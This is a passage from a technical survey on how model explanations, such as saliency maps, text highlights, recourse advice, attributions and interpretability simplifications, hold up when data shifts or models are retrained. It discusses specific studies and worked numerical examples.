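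Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran a much larger test on natural shifts. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, froze them, and examined 303,768 decisions by each model at NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each decision, they divided the share of the saliency map that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the image, to see whether this ratio could identify findings that the model had reported wrongly.

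For the convolutional network, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong findings. The researchers measured how well the ratio ranked correct findings above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The ratio scored 0.484 at NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's confidence, measured as the distance from its decision threshold, scored 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685 at the same sites.

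Adding the ratio to a warning system based on confidence made the system worse in Hanoi. At NIH, findings whose maps were more concentrated on the chest had been slightly more likely to be wrong, given the model's confidence, so the system learned to rate them as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, the relation was reversed. Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings, because within single findings the ratio was close to chance at predicting errors at both sites. The mix can also hide changes in the maps. At Stanford, five of the six findings compared had less concentrated maps than at NIH, but the median over all findings was nearly the same.

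Chapagai and colleagues did not test faithfulness, and a map of a wrong finding may accurately show how the model went wrong. For the convolutional network, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the complete map adds up to a multiple of the model's score minus a constant. A confident false alarm therefore has strong evidence somewhere in the image, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct finding.

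The maps were also imprecise. On Stanford images, the peak of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the region radiologists had marked for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points placed by other radiologists. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with brain scans, where transformers' maps often highlighted the image border.

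Counting the errors at the new hospital was a more useful check. With the threshold chosen at NIH, the convolutional network found 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, even though it still ranked Stanford's patients fairly well. A new threshold could correct much of that, but choosing one requires labeled cases from the new hospital rather than saliency maps.

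### New scanners, cameras and damaged images

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment. *SCORPION* (2025) isolates the effect of the scanner by using images of the same tissue from several scanners, and finds that a network's internal features clearly distinguish the scanners. The same design would suit a test of saliency maps, because any difference between maps of the same tissue must come from the scanner or from noise in the saliency method.

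Saliency maps can vary considerably even when images look the same. *CAMEO* (2026) added noise too faint to see to 3,000 skin images and compared the Grad-CAM maps before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.758, and it fell below 0.7 for 24.8% of the images. A clinic that buys a new camera therefore needs to know how much its maps varied with the old one before it attributes a change to the new camera.

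Some studies add marks to the image instead. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) put a date or a health-service logo on photographs of the eye and measured how much the explanations before and after overlapped. For the optic disc, the overlap after adding a date was 0.96 to 0.98, but in one case a logo reduced an explanation's overlap to 0.45. The researchers treat high overlap as a good result, which is right if the model ignores the logo. But if the model responds to it, as the COVID-19 networks responded to markers, a faithful explanation has to change.

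Blur and noise can change a model's explanation and its accuracy together. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) studied models that predict named concepts in an image and then use them to choose a class. As motion blur went from mildest to most severe, the rank correlation for the concepts fell from 0.80 to 0.36 and accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.18.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes medical image models whose saliency maps emphasized different regions after fine-tuning, although the models classified as well as before. The paper argues that a claim of stability should name the attribution method, since the result may differ with another method, even for the same two models.

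### Why deletion tests mislead after a shift

A deletion test measures how faithful a saliency map is to the model. The analyst divides the image into patches, deletes them from most to least salient, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, which gives a small area under the confidence curve. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most salient patches first, so a larger area is better.

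The model has rarely seen images with pieces missing, so its confidence may fall because the analyst removed the evidence or because the picture now looks unfamiliar. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured the difference with a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They repeated the deletion test with different ways of removing a patch. Black patches were darker than anything in the scans, minimum-intensity patches matched the darkest point of each scan, and attention masking made the transformer ignore the patch. The table gives the area under the curve for three orders of deletion, including one based on HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM.

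| Order of deletion | Black patches | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When deleted patches were replaced with black, deleting them at random lowered confidence about as fast as using either map to choose them. All the scores are close to one third, roughly what guessing among three classes would give, so the first few black patches seem to have been enough to disrupt the model's predictions. An analyst who used only this test would conclude that HiResCAM was no better than chance. With attention masking, both maps were clearly better than random deletion. But attention masking works only for transformers, and a scan with many patches missing may still be unlike the scans the model was trained on.

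Poolpol and colleagues took all their scans from one dataset. Scans from a new hospital would add a further difficulty because they are already somewhat unfamiliar to the model before the analyst deletes anything. Suppose deleting the highlighted region of a scan from the original hospital lowers the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3. At the new hospital, the confidence starts at 0.6 and also ends at 0.3. The fall is half as large, even if the map highlights exactly the pixels that matter in both scans. A fill that looks ordinary in one hospital's images may also look strange in another's. Deletion scores from two hospitals are therefore hard to compare unless the analyst also reports the score for random deletion at each.

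### Text highlights

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found the same problem in text in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. They trained the language model BERT on one set of reviews to judge whether they were favorable, then applied it unchanged to others. They selected the words to highlight using five attribution methods and, separately, at random.

Two scores measured faithfulness. Let p be the model's probability for the class it chose after reading the full text. Leaving aside cases where removing words raises that probability, the scores are

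comprehensiveness = [p(full text) − p(text without highlights)] / [p(full text) − p(empty text)]

sufficiency = 1 − [p(full text) − p(highlights only)] / [p(full text) − p(empty text)]

Both are higher when the highlights matter more. The researchers averaged them over highlights that covered 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

They expected the scores to fall on unfamiliar reviews, but in many cases the scores rose. The table gives some results for the model trained on Yelp business reviews. SST and IMDB contain film reviews. DeepLift compares the activity of each neuron with its activity on an empty input, and scaled attention multiplies the model's attention weights by their gradients.

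| Test reviews | Comprehensiveness: DeepLift | Comprehensiveness: random | Sufficiency: scaled attention | Sufficiency: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

DeepLift's margin over random words in comprehensiveness is 0.04 in all three rows, despite its apparent improvement on film reviews. For scaled attention on SST, sufficiency rises by 0.13 while the margin over random words shrinks from 0.09 to 0.04. Without the random baseline, an analyst would report that the highlights had become more faithful when they had, if anything, become less faithful.

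One possible reason is that the denominator shrinks on unfamiliar text. If the model is less sure about such text, p(full text) may be closer to p(empty text), and dividing by this smaller difference raises the comprehensiveness of any highlight, even a random one. The direction of the change also varies between studies. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) repeated the comparison with the same random baseline and found higher scores on familiar text, except for the model trained on Yelp.

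Some methods' comprehensiveness scores rise by more on new text than the score for random words does. When Chrysostomou and Aletras trained a model on SST and tested it on IMDB, the comprehensiveness of scaled attention rose from 0.39 to 0.54, and its lead over random words grew from 0.20 to 0.31. Other methods scored below random words. With a model trained on Amazon reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, plain attention scored 0.22 for comprehensiveness and random words scored 0.27. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method on new text only if it beats random highlights there. This check needs no labels, so a company could run it on the first batch of reviews from a new market.

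## Reasons and advice given before the model was retrained

When a lender retrains its model, some applicants have already received reasons and advice based on the old one. A reason for a past refusal remains true of that decision, but the advice may no longer be valid because the new model will make the next decision.

### Why the cheapest advice is fragile

Researchers usually define recourse as the cheapest change that reverses a decision. If x is the refused applicant's features, c(x, x′) is the cost of changing them to x′, and f returns 1 for approval, the problem is to

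minimize c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = 1

Advice to rejected applicants is often chosen to minimize the total change across all features, each measured in standard deviations. Going further into the approved region requires more change, so this advice ends on the decision boundary or just past it. Even a small move of the boundary in the wrong direction can then make the new model refuse someone who did exactly what the lender asked.

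For a linear model, the margin that would prevent this is easy to calculate. Suppose the lender approves an applicant when the weighted sum w·x reaches a threshold, and retraining can change the weights by any vector δ of length at most ε. The new score is w·x + δ·x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ·x is never below −ε‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x, and it reaches that value when δ points directly away from x. The worst-case score is therefore

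w·x − ε‖x‖

Advice that survives every such change has to leave a margin of ε‖x‖ above the threshold.

Suppose a model scores applicants on income and savings, measured in standard deviations from the average, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and approves scores of at least 1. An applicant with average savings and an income one standard deviation above average scores 0.6. The smallest change to a single feature that would raise the score to 1 is an increase in savings of half a standard deviation, or 5,000 if a standard deviation is 10,000. If retraining can move the weights by a distance of up to ε = 0.1, the worst-case score after that increase is 1 − 0.1 × √(1² + 0.5²) = 0.89, and the applicant is refused. To be approved even in the worst case, the applicant has to save about 6,500, or 30% more. With ε = 0.2, the figure is about 8,200.

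The margin also depends on features that the model currently ignores, because retraining might give them some weight. If the applicant were two standard deviations from average on a third feature with a weight of zero, the safe amount at ε = 0.1 would be about 8,000 instead of 6,500.

### How often retraining invalidates advice

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, proved that cheaper advice is more likely to fail if the boundary moves by a random amount that averages zero. They also derived a failure rate for linear models whose boundary moves a distance d into the approved region without turning. If people who follow the advice end up an average distance a past the old boundary, and these distances follow an exponential distribution, the share of advice that fails is

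1 − e^(−d/a)

When the boundary moves as far as the average distance, 63% of the advice fails.

They then measured failures on real data. They trained a model on one dataset, generated advice for the people it classified unfavorably, and trained the same kind of model on a second dataset. Advice failed if the second model would still turn down a person who had followed it. The pairs of datasets were bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, pupils' grades from Jordan and Kuwait, and German credit data before and after errors were corrected. The table gives the failure rates for advice that moves each person to the nearest favorable point.

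| Model | Bail, two years later | Grades, another country | Credit, corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 66.0% | 3.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76.5% | 36.8% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 57.1% | 23.7% |
| Small neural network | 91.4% | 50.0% | No advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0% |

These failures were not apparent from the models' accuracy. The logistic regression for bail was 94% accurate on the 1978 data, and its replacement was 95% accurate on the 1980 data, yet almost all of the advice failed.

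Covariate shift alone can invalidate advice once the model is refitted. In a simulation, Rawal and colleagues shifted the averages of both features without changing the true boundary. The original and refitted models were both more than 99% accurate. When the averages moved down, the advice stayed valid, but when they moved up, more of it failed as the shift grew. The advice was so close to the boundary that a tiny difference between the two fitted lines could probably make it fail.

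Some of the failures in the table may not come from a shift. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which retraining on the same data was enough to invalidate advice. Rawal and colleagues did not measure how much advice fails when both datasets come from the same population. The samples of pupils were also small, with 129 from Jordan and 122 from Kuwait, so chance could explain many of the failures in that comparison.

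*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) introduces ROAR, a method for giving advice that leaves a margin for changes in the model. ROAR searches for the advice with the lowest worst-case total of two terms, a penalty for being refused and a multiple of the effort the advice requires. It alternates between finding the change in the model's weights, within a set limit, that most raises this total and adjusting the advice to lower it.

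"Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse" tests ROAR on the corrected German credit data and on loans to small businesses in California between 1989 and 2012, with the second model trained on later loans. It tests a geographic shift on student records from two Portuguese schools, so it has no lending result for that kind of shift. The table gives the average cost and the failure rate for logistic regression. "Actionable recourse" is an earlier method that considers only changes a person could make.

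| Shift | Nearest point: cost | Nearest point: failed | Actionable recourse: cost | Actionable recourse: failed | ROAR: cost | ROAR: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected credit data | 1.02 | 46% | 0.85 | 47% | 3.13 | 6% |
| Later business loans | 3.57 | 69% | 1.50 | 84% | 3.14 | 2% |
| Another school | 8.37 | 71% | 5.29 | 57% | 10.88 | 33% |

The failure rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the experiment. Rawal and colleagues found that nearest-point advice failed in 4% of cases, while Upadhyay and colleagues found that it failed in 46%, although both used the same correction to the German data, the same type of model and much the same method. A bank could not use either figure to predict its own failure rate.

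ROAR's advice failed much less often, but following it took two to four times as much effort as following the easiest alternative. On the business loans, it took slightly less effort than nearest-point advice. This is consistent with a trade-off between effort and failure, because the nearest-point method hadn't found the easiest advice there. Actionable recourse took less than half as much effort.

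For nonlinear models, ROAR bases its advice on a linear surrogate fitted with LIME, so the advice inherits the surrogate's errors. With a neural network on the German data, 22% of the advice would have failed even on the original model.

### Who pays for the margin

Some of ROAR's extra cost comes from poor optimization. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change*, point out that ROAR's search can stop at a suboptimal solution, even for a linear model. They give an exact solution for the case where the limit on model change applies to the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. They compare methods by "price", the same worst-case total of refusal penalty and weighted cost that ROAR tries to minimize. ROAR's price was 21 to 100% higher than the optimum on German credit data and 63 to 2,500% higher on business loans. The largest gap seems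 to come from a few very bad results, since ROAR's average price on business loans was 1.04 with a spread of 1.75. A high price can mean that the advice risks refusal or that it demands too much.

Kyaw and colleagues claim the same guarantee for other limits, including the Euclidean one used above, but their proof assumes the worst case changes a single weight. In the savings example, changing one weight by 0.1 lowers the score by at most 0.10, while changing both lowers it by 0.11. Their published comparison with ROAR limits the sum of absolute changes, so this error does not affect it.

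Better optimization cannot remove the margin. In the savings example, the extra 1,500 is already the least that guarantees approval. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse*, object to demanding such a guarantee because it assumes that retraining will change the weights in the way most harmful to the advice given, which can require unrealistically large changes from the applicant. They instead fit a linear surrogate near the boundary, shift it into the approved region by an amount the lender chooses, and find the smallest change that takes the applicant across the shifted line. The applicant must still meet a margin, but without a worst-case guarantee.

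Another objection is that the margin requires more effort from some groups than from others. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, tested ROAR and two other robust methods on 39 datasets. On most of them, the settings whose advice stayed valid more often also sent people to regions where favorable outcomes far outnumbered unfavorable ones. Such regions usually reflect how the majority behaves. Differences in effort between demographic groups also tended to grow under these settings. The savings example shows one way such differences can arise, because the applicant who was unusual on an unrelated feature had to save 8,000 instead of 6,500.

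Ganesh and colleagues propose that the lender share the burden of keeping old advice valid by training k models of about equal accuracy and deploying one under which the advice still holds. If one person's advice would remain valid under a randomly chosen model with probability p, it would remain valid under at least one of k independent models with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.5 and ten models, this is 99.9%.

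The calculation covers only one person, but the lender must deploy one model for everyone, and different applicants may need different models. In the experiments, choosing the best of ten models increased the share of advice that remained valid, mainly where that share had been middling. But Ganesh and colleagues drew the first and second populations at random from the same dataset. After a real shift, every accurate model might reject applicants who followed the old advice, and the lender would have to choose between accuracy and honoring that advice. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) describes another remedy, by Ferrario and Loi, who add counterfactual examples to the training data so that later models are more likely to approve people who followed earlier advice. The same conflict arises if borrowers who follow the advice have become riskier. A lender could also score returning applicants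 with the old model for a fixed period and accept any losses.

### Advice that fails because people or the economy change

Advice can fail even if the lender never retrains the model. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) considers a fixed model and people whose circumstances follow a trend while they carry out the advice. Suppose the applicant in the savings example puts aside the safe amount of 6,500, but higher rents use up 2,000 of their existing savings in the meantime. Their score is then 0.96, and the lender, still using the same model, refuses them.

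De Toni and colleagues prove that no fixed margin keeps advice valid under every trend and delay. They recommend forecasting the person's circumstances when the action is complete and choosing advice that works for the whole range of forecasts. This advice can still fail if the forecast is poor. Recalculating the advice later may not help much, since the new advice also takes time to follow.

The advice can also change the population. König and colleagues give the example of a company that selects software engineers for interview. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A degree teaches skills, but software can generate GitHub activity. If many rejected applicants follow advice to increase their activity, activity stops indicating skill, and the retrained model no longer uses it. This is a concept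 shift caused by the explanation. A margin for small changes in the weights does not protect against it, because the weight on activity can fall to zero.

In a simulation based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed standard advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining. It didn't fall for people who had received advice meant to improve their actual qualifications. König and colleagues made symptoms of ability easier to change than its causes, so the result shows how badly standard advice can fail in that situation but not how common the situation is.

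Advice to change a real cause is safer, but it can also fail. In one constructed example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the model accepts any group in which at least half are qualified. It refuses applicants who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who also tend to lack an unrecorded trait that affects whether they are qualified. If they all get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders drops to 43%, and the retrained model refuses everyone with a degree.

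### Whether attributions survive retraining

An applicant who learns that they were refused mainly because of low income may try to earn more, even without specific advice. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) measured how often such reasons change when a neural network is retrained. For a dataset on national life expectancy, they trained the first network on data from before 2012 and the second on data from all years. For a credit dataset and an income dataset, they added a little random noise to the training inputs.

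In the table, the first figure is the average share of the top three features that stayed in the top three with the same sign. The second is the share of cases in which all three did. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input.

| Attribution method | Life expectancy | Credit | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 63%, 18% | 51%, 7% | 87%, 62% |
| LIME | 69%, 27% | 63%, 18% | 95%, 86% |
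| SHAP | 58%, 13% | 64%, 19% | 88%, 65% |
| SmoothGrad | 94%, 91% | 94%, 90% | 98%, 96% |

On the credit data, all three of a person's main SHAP reasons survived retraining in only 19% of cases. The income data has six features, which makes agreement easier. LIME and SHAP also vary between runs on the same model, as Hwang and colleagues found for SHAP, so retraining did not cause all of the disagreement. The attributions probably looked more stable than they would be in practice, because both networks started from the same random weights and the second life expectancy dataset contained the first.

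SmoothGrad's high scores do not show that it is more faithful, since averaging can remove real differences between two models along with the noise.

Meyer and colleagues also derived what makes attributions stable. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training. If γ is its strength, L measures how sensitive the first model is to small changes in its inputs, and D is the distance between the two datasets, then under simplifying assumptions the weights change by at most

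√(L × D / γ) + a small constant

Quadrupling the weight decay halves the main term. The effect of a given weight change on the gradients depends partly on the curvature of the network's activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each unit.

Both predictions held in the experiments. On the life expectancy data, the average change in the gradient fell from 0.295 without weight decay to 0.150 with a decay of 0.001 and 0.003 with a decay of 0.01. Replacing the usual activation function, which has a sharp corner, with a smooth one lowered the change from 0.150 to 0.076. Weight decay probably shrinks the gradients, which would also reduce the differences between them. But agreement on the top five features, which doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, improved as well.

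Meyer and colleagues advise developers to use as much weight decay and as smooth an activation function as accuracy allows, and to fine-tune the old model instead of training a new one from scratch. This advice is reasonable if the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged. After a concept shift, a model that keeps its old explanations may have failed to learn what changed.

### Old explanations of a fraud detector

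An old attribution can differ from a new one and still identify features that matter to the new model. Ozechi tested this on the fraud data, which has 376 features and covers 354,324 training transactions and four later periods of 59,054 each. When Ozechi replaced the top five features from the new attributions, the refitted models' scores moved by 3.6 to 4.1%. Replacing the top five from the old attributions moved them by 2.7 to 3.0%, or 72 to 77% as much.

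The shortfall may have little to do with the change in transactions. An isolation forest chooses its splits at random, and Ozechi's attribution method, ExIFFI, computes importance from the paths through one set of trees. Two forests trained on the same data with different random seeds would probably also respond more strongly to their own attributions than to each other's. Such a shortfall would appear at the first refit and then stay about the same size, as Ozechi's did. Refitting on the original data with a new seed would show how much of the shortfall is due to drift.

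The 9.1% fall in the frozen model's faithfulness score has a similar problem. Ozechi trained four more forests, each on one of the later periods, and their scores also fell by 3.5 to 10.7% between the first period and the last. The forest trained on the last period scored 3.06% on the first period and 2.89% on the last. If distance from the training data caused the decline, this forest should have scored highest on the period it was trained on.

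The test itself may have caused the decline. If important features in later transactions are closer to the training-period medians that replace them, the score changes less, even when the attribution is correct. The result is also a percentage of the original anomaly score, so the same change gives a lower result if anomaly scores rise. Repeating the test on the frozen model with random features in each period, and comparing the results, would help separate these effects from a real loss of faithfulness.

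Ozechi concluded that there was no concept shift because neither of two tests gave a significant result. But the frozen model became much worse at detecting fraud. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 46%. The fraud rate fell only from 4.3% to 3.8%, which is probably too little to explain the decline.

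Covariate shift could still be the cause, because an isolation forest never learns from fraud labels. In one of the tests, a random forest that did learn from the labels performed about as well on later transactions as on earlier ones, which supports Ozechi's conclusion. The other test, of whether knowing the fraud label helps a classifier tell later transactions from earlier ones, is weak. The classifier was already 68 to 70% accurate without the label. Since only about 4% of transactions are fraudulent, even a complete change in which ones were fraudulent would raise that accuracy by only two or three percentage points. The test could easily miss a partial change.

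Ozechi's advice to regenerate explanations after every model update is sensible whatever the cause, but the study does not establish that drift made the explanations less faithful.

### Models that agree on predictions

When a new model makes similar predictions to the old one, a developer might assume that it makes them for the same reasons. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Surrogate Fidelity*, that an open language model can explain a closed one. They gave eleven models from four families yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favored one answer. They then deleted one sentence at a time and used the change in this measure as the sentence's attribution.

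They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear function of the other's explains. The median over all pairs of models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Repeated measurements of the attributions gave an r² of at least 0.913, so noise explains little of the gap.

Most of the gap comes from both models predicting the right answer. When the correct answer was yes, median agreement was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. When it was no, the medians were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed far more than predictions did (0.559 against 0.214 for yes, and 0.508 against 0.197 for no). So attributions do not always agree less than predictions do. But high overall agreement in predictions can come mostly from both models getting the answers right, and it is a poor indicator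 of whether they used the same evidence.

Agreement also varies between questions. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence influenced GPT-4o most. In the third of cases where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen's predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words. In the other cases, Qwen's predictions were right 47% of the time.

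A retrained model usually has more in common with its predecessor than models from different companies have with each other. The study's closest comparison is between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, successive models of the same size, with an r² of 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for attributions. Attributions may therefore carry over between versions better than the median suggests. A developer can check this without labeled data by deleting the same sentences from both versions' inputs and comparing how their outputs change.

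## Simplified accounts of a network's internals on new inputs

Deleting sentences can show which parts of a text a language model relies on, but not how the network processes them. Researchers who study that processing usually base their description on a sample of one kind of input. That description may be inaccurate for other inputs even if the network hasn't changed.

### How researchers look inside a transformer

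Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, such as words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers called its hidden state. In each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP then processes each token separately.

An attention head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for every token it can attend to. It scores each of those tokens by the product q·k and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much it copies from each token. Researchers can read these weights directly, and call them the attention pattern. For example, a head that gives nearly all its weight to the last unclosed bracket probably helps to match brackets.

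The query and key vectors are harder to read, so researchers simplify them. They may collect vectors from a sample of inputs, find the few directions that account for most of their size, and discard the rest. Or they may sort the vectors into clusters and replace each one with the center of its cluster. Both results depend on the sample. If q₁ and k₁ are the parts of the vectors that a projection keeps, and q₂ and k₂ the parts it discards, the original score is

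q·k = q₁·k₁ + q₂·k₂

The simplified head uses only the first term. Suppose that on familiar inputs the correct bracket scores higher than its closest rival by 3 in the first term and by 0.5 in the second. Both heads choose it. If on a new input the correct bracket scores 0.5 lower in the first term and 2 higher in the second, the original head still chooses it but the simplified head doesn't.

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it: they remove its contribution and check whether the behavior disappears. They can set its output to zero, replace it with its average over a set of inputs, or replace it with its output on a different input. The inputs that supply the replacement act as a reference population, much like the one in a Shapley attribution. Researchers also look for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that perform a task. To check a circuit,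 they ablate everything outside it and see whether the behavior remains.

### Brackets and computer code

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified transformers still match the originals on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 20 types of brackets, nested at most ten deep, and measured how often the models correctly predicted the type of a closing bracket. The original models were always right on familiar arrangements of brackets, almost always right on new ones, and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting, where guessing would be right 5% of the time.

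The models seemed to use an algorithm a person might write. The first layer computed how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second searched for the most recent unmatched bracket at the same depth. Friedman and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 training sequences to simplify the second layer's queries and keys, then ran the simplified models on all the test sets.

A simplified model that kept only four of the 32 dimensions matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of familiar arrangements but often disagreed with it on new ones, where the original was still almost perfect. Clustering produced a similar gap. With eight dimensions, the simplified model failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. The strongest directions in the sample distinguished odd from even depths but represented the exact depth less precisely, which was enough for familiar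 sequences but not for harder ones.

Another simplification, which requires no sample of inputs, gives all the attention to the highest-scoring token. When Friedman and colleagues applied it, the simplified model matched the original on familiar and new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. The original often gave the right bracket the most attention but spread too much over the others, and the simplification removed that mistake. An analyst who tested only the simplified model would overestimate how accurate the original is on deep nesting.

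Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models consistently agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The comparison included only characters that the original predicted correctly, so the gap is not simply due to lower model accuracy. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

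Most heads had smaller gaps than this one, and some shifts produced no visible gap. Simplified models matched the original about as well on more deeply nested Java as on ordinary Java, perhaps because surrounding code often reveals the bracket type. A test that put a familiar verb into new commands also showed no gap. The loss seems to depend on whether the new inputs require information that the simplification discarded. A larger sample that includes the new inputs might help, although Friedman and colleagues note that a feature can matter for generalization and still be too weak for the simplification to keep.

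### What a neuron seems to respond to

The choice of text can also mislead researchers who study single neurons. They commonly run a network on many sentences and look for a theme among those that activate a neuron most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, warn that a neuron in the language model BERT can seem to represent one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex.

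They attribute this partly to the narrow range of possible sentences in any ordinary collection of text. Suppose a neuron responds to both dates and song titles. In a collection of history articles, the sentences that activate it most would all contain dates, and in a collection of music reviews, nearly all would contain song titles. A researcher using either collection would find a clear theme and might conclude that the neuron represents only that. A given sentence produces the same activation whichever collection it comes from.

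The same illusion affects directions in the network, which are combinations of neurons, as well as single neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking an interpretation on several datasets. An interpretation that holds across them is more credible, but a new population may still contain a kind of sentence that none of them included.

### Patterns that predict a rule without producing it

Even so, studying a network on familiar inputs can reveal how it will handle unfamiliar ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data equally well, because each training string satisfied both or neither. A counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A nesting rule also requires every closing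 parenthesis to match an earlier opening one.

All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but were incorrectly nested. Some models accepted nearly all of these strings, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected most of them.

The researchers tried to predict this difference from attention patterns on familiar strings. In some models, a head consistently gave either more or less attention to positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head, so the method missed them.

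Model depth and other training settings predicted the rule even better than the attention pattern did, with an AUC of 0.95 against 0.85 on models held out from the analysis. But when Li and colleagues held out every model with a particular combination of settings, the AUC fell to 0.54 for training settings and 0.73 for attention, so the attention pattern contained information that the settings didn't.

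They found a weaker relationship in 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. These models could learn to move either the sentence's first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and the training sentences fitted both rules. Of the 59 models with an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. The rate for the other 20 models, calculated from the published figures, was about 40%.

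Ablation showed that such patterns do not always cause the behavior they predict. Li and colleagues ablated every head in the parentheses models by making it spread its attention evenly. Models with heads that attended to nesting errors in the unfamiliar strings then followed the nesting rule less often, but models with heads that attended to the correctly nested positions followed it more often. The second type of head had therefore been making models less likely to follow the rule, even though its presence predicted that they would. In the question models, ablating the relevant heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

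The question models are the clearer case of prediction without causation. For the parentheses result, the researchers had classified heads by their behavior on unfamiliar strings. The prediction required classifying heads by their behavior on familiar strings, and with that classification, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads of the second type switched to attending to nesting errors on unfamiliar strings.

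A pattern can predict a behavior it doesn't produce if both have the same cause. A falling barometer predicts rain because lower air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. Similarly, training that leads a network to represent nesting may produce both a head that tracks nesting and other components that apply the rule. An explanation based on that head would not be faithful, but it could still help a developer predict how the model will behave.

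Such a prediction is based on a particular population of models as well as a population of inputs. Li and colleagues could measure the relationship because they had hundreds of models trained in similar ways, and it was weaker for models trained with new settings. A developer with a single large model would have to assume that a relationship found in other models holds for theirs.

### Claims that something exists and claims that nothing is missing

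Suppose researchers test 1,000 prompts and find that a head copies a name on all of them. If the model is frozen, the head will do the same on those prompts next year, because the same input produces the same activations. The claim "this component does X on these inputs" therefore remains true however the population changes. But the head might behave differently on other prompts, like the heads that switched in the study by Li and colleagues.

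The claim "nothing else does X" is more vulnerable. Ablation can show that no other component mattered on the prompts tested, but the claim is false for all the prompts the model will receive if even one of them activates another component.

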